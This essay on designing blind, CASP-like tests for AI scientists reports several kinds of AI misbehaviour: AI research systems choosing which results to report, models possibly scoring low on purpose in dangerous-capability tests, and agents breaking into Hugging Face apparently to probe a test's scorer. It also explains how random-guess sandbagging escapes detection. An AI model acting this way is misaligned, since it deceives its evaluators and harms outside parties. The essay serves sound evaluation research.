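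Tu and colleagues' results are a reason for doubt. Their agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so AI systems can agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions. Another flaw in the comparison of AI scientists was that the top-scoring papers came from FARS, a company whose research proposals all the other systems had to follow.

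Even a good judge can be misled by a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that two AI research systems chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, favouring those that did well. The same kind of selective reporting made early protein predictions look better than they were, but here the AI systems do the selecting. Reviewers who could read the systems' logs caught such problems more often.

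Evaluators can test a project's individual claims. *When AI Does Science* (2025) treated the findings of an AI scientist called KOSMOS as hypotheses and checked them against simple null models, which show how strong a pattern chance alone would produce. In a blind version, evaluators could ask for predictions about data that nobody had yet collected. The results would show whether the claims were true, but not whether the project had been worth doing.

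When AI systems may outperform their judges, evaluators usually fall back on marking schemes. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used one for open research problems because each had several valid solutions. An AI judge scored proposals from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human experts. This comparison is useful only while the experts can recognise ideas better than their own.

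### Advice on contested questions

If a city asks an AI system whether to cap rents, part of the advice is a forecast of what would happen to rents and housebuilding. The city could record that forecast and wait, as seismologists do with earthquake forecasts. But it would see the results of only one policy, and it could not easily separate them from the effects of changes in interest rates or migration. Scoring many such forecasts across many cities would help, but it would take years.

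The advice also depends on how much weight the city gives current tenants compared with people who want to move there. Measurement can't settle that, so there is no independent answer to hide from the system. An evaluator could ask experts or residents which advice they prefer, but a persuasive system could win even with bad advice.

### The case for more tests like CASP

Advocates start from this weakness in human judgement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states, "Fluent scientific prose is not discovery." It cites CASP and calls for judging AI scientists by what they discover prospectively. Tu and colleagues write that an experimental outcome "cannot be recalled from training data or won by flattering a judge model". A reader's verdict becomes less informative as a system becomes more persuasive, but the system's persuasiveness does not affect a measurement.

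Founders of several blind tests propose a permanent organisation in Conscience's *BEACON*. The founders include John Moult of CASP, Aled Edwards of CACHE and Gustavo Stolovitzky of DREAM, a series of challenges in biology and medicine. They argue that AI produces hypotheses "at a pace that has completely outstripped traditional peer review", and that independent assessment is a proven remedy. BEACON would run challenges in six areas, including drug discovery and virtual cells, and develop new methods of assessment.

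Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method* argues for such competitions on the grounds that they produce scientific progress. It examines which conditions made AlphaFold possible and whether funders could recreate them in other sciences. The conditions it lists are a precisely defined task, open data, an agreed measure and a public ranking. It adds a proposal from the biologist Erika DeBenedictis that organisers be able to generate new data on demand. No single researcher has much reason to pay for these things because everyone benefits from them.

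This case is strong for particular sciences, but AlphaFold's success also depended on the PDB, which Renaissance Philanthropy says would cost an estimated $15 billion to recreate. A good blind test cannot supply the data a field needs for progress, though it can show that the data is lacking, as CASP did with RNA.

### The limits of what can be measured

The most basic objection is that CASP tests only what a laboratory can measure. Formal proofs and future events extend the range of checkable answers, but they do not test whether a system can choose a worthwhile question, which is a large part of research, or decide what matters, which is a large part of advice. BEACON's founders acknowledge a version of this problem in one of their six areas, treatments for single patients, where they say no "ground truth" exists and assessors will need new methods.

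The objection therefore limits what evaluators can conclude from a score. Even if an AI system predicts experimental results better than any chemist, evaluators would need other evidence before trusting it to choose which experiments to run.

### A new leader every seven weeks

CASP's timetable is too slow for general AI systems. According to Epoch AI (2026), the leading model changes about every seven weeks, or about 15 times between one CASP and the next.

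Other blind tests run more often than CASP. First Proof held rounds in February, June and October 2026 and plans another for January 2027. Inductive lists three OpenADMET challenges in 2026, and CAMEO tests servers every week.

Finding enough questions is the harder problem. Estimating a success rate of around 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 independent questions. A new set every seven weeks would require more than 700 a year, whereas First Proof used 30 across its three rounds in 2026. Organisers could use fewer by testing old and new models on the same questions, since paired comparisons are more precise, but only while developers keep the old models available.

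Evaluators can also use a slow blind test to check a fast public one. If a model's score on a public benchmark is much higher than its score on new questions of similar difficulty, leakage has probably inflated the public score. Evaluators could then test every new model on the public benchmark and repeat the blind comparison a few times a year.

### From test cases to other work

Success on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that summer, powered one of the five systems in First Proof's third round in October. Every solution that system submitted contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally weaker than the best model of December 2025. The software around Kimi K3 may have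 contributed to this result, but all five systems faced the same ten problems.

Similarity to known work also matters within a single test. In the second round, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its author had already published for a related question. No system made substantial progress on another geometry problem. An average over ten problems hides that difference, so organisers should report how close each question is to earlier work, as CASP does with templates.

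Another approach is to test the evaluators' own predictions. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* points out that deployed models receive a much wider range of requests than any laboratory test contains, and proposes scoring predictions of how models will behave. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, which applies a related idea, entrants see some of an AI system's results and predict how it will do on items they have not seen.

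In such a contest the hidden answer is the AI system's own response, which is much easier to obtain than a crystal structure, so organisers can use thousands of cases. But if the unseen items resemble the seen ones, the winners will have shown only that they can predict performance on similar items.

### When a low score pays

CASP's entrants want to win, and its rules exist to stop them from looking better than they are. A company testing its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay the release. The model might also underperform if it could infer that a high score would lead to restrictions.

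Hiding the answers does not prevent a system from scoring below its ability. A high score on a sound blind test is good evidence of ability, because a system is unlikely to get hundreds of unseen answers right by chance. A low score could mean that the system lacks the ability, refused to use it or concealed it. The refusals in *Science Prediction Universe* show how a test can fail to measure ability even without deception. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 cover only the tasks they were willing to finish, and are little evidence of what they could do on the others.

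Evaluators can detect deliberate failure when a system scores well below chance. On 100 yes-or-no questions, guessing nearly always gives between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a system that scored 25 almost certainly knew many of the answers and chose wrong ones on purpose. A system that hid its knowledge by guessing at random would escape detection, so a blind test can show that a dangerous ability exists but cannot rule one out.

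### Agents that act on the test

A CASP entrant submits a file of coordinates, which does nothing when opened, but an AI agent runs programs for hours and may try to reach the scoring software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

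The best protection is to keep the answers and scoring software out of the agent's reach and accept only inert files from it. Tu and colleagues kept the measurements in a separate container and monitored the agents' web access. The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof similarly ran their checks on an inert export, in case the original code contained anything malicious. These measures protect the score, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment can still do harm elsewhere.

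### Who would run it, and with what answers

A workable version would probably be a group of tests in different fields, with shared rules and a permanent staff. The organisers would have to run the systems themselves. When companies ran their own attempts at First Proof in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

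First Proof is the most developed working model. Since its second round, it has run every system on its own rented computers and hidden the systems' identities from the reviewers. The people who wrote the second round's problems also agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the source code.

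First Proof's funders include the US defence research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI for Math Fund and Google.org. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had systems in the third round, gave unrestricted donations. It said in June that company donations did not pay its editors or directors. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

BEACON has a broader plan but was still looking for founding partners. Each partner would get a seat on its governance committee, so an AI company that joined would help oversee the body judging its products. BEACON would need to exclude AI companies or keep their representatives out of decisions about the tests.

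Answers to scientific questions would have to come from many laboratories, because several hundred measurements from one project can amount to only a handful of independent cases. The organisers could obtain some answers cheaply by using results that laboratories were about to publish, and could commission others to fill gaps. Rounds every three or four months seem feasible where measurements are quick, and questions from slower fields could be added as they became available. The organisers would need to report results for each field separately, because an overall average would change whenever the mix of questions did.
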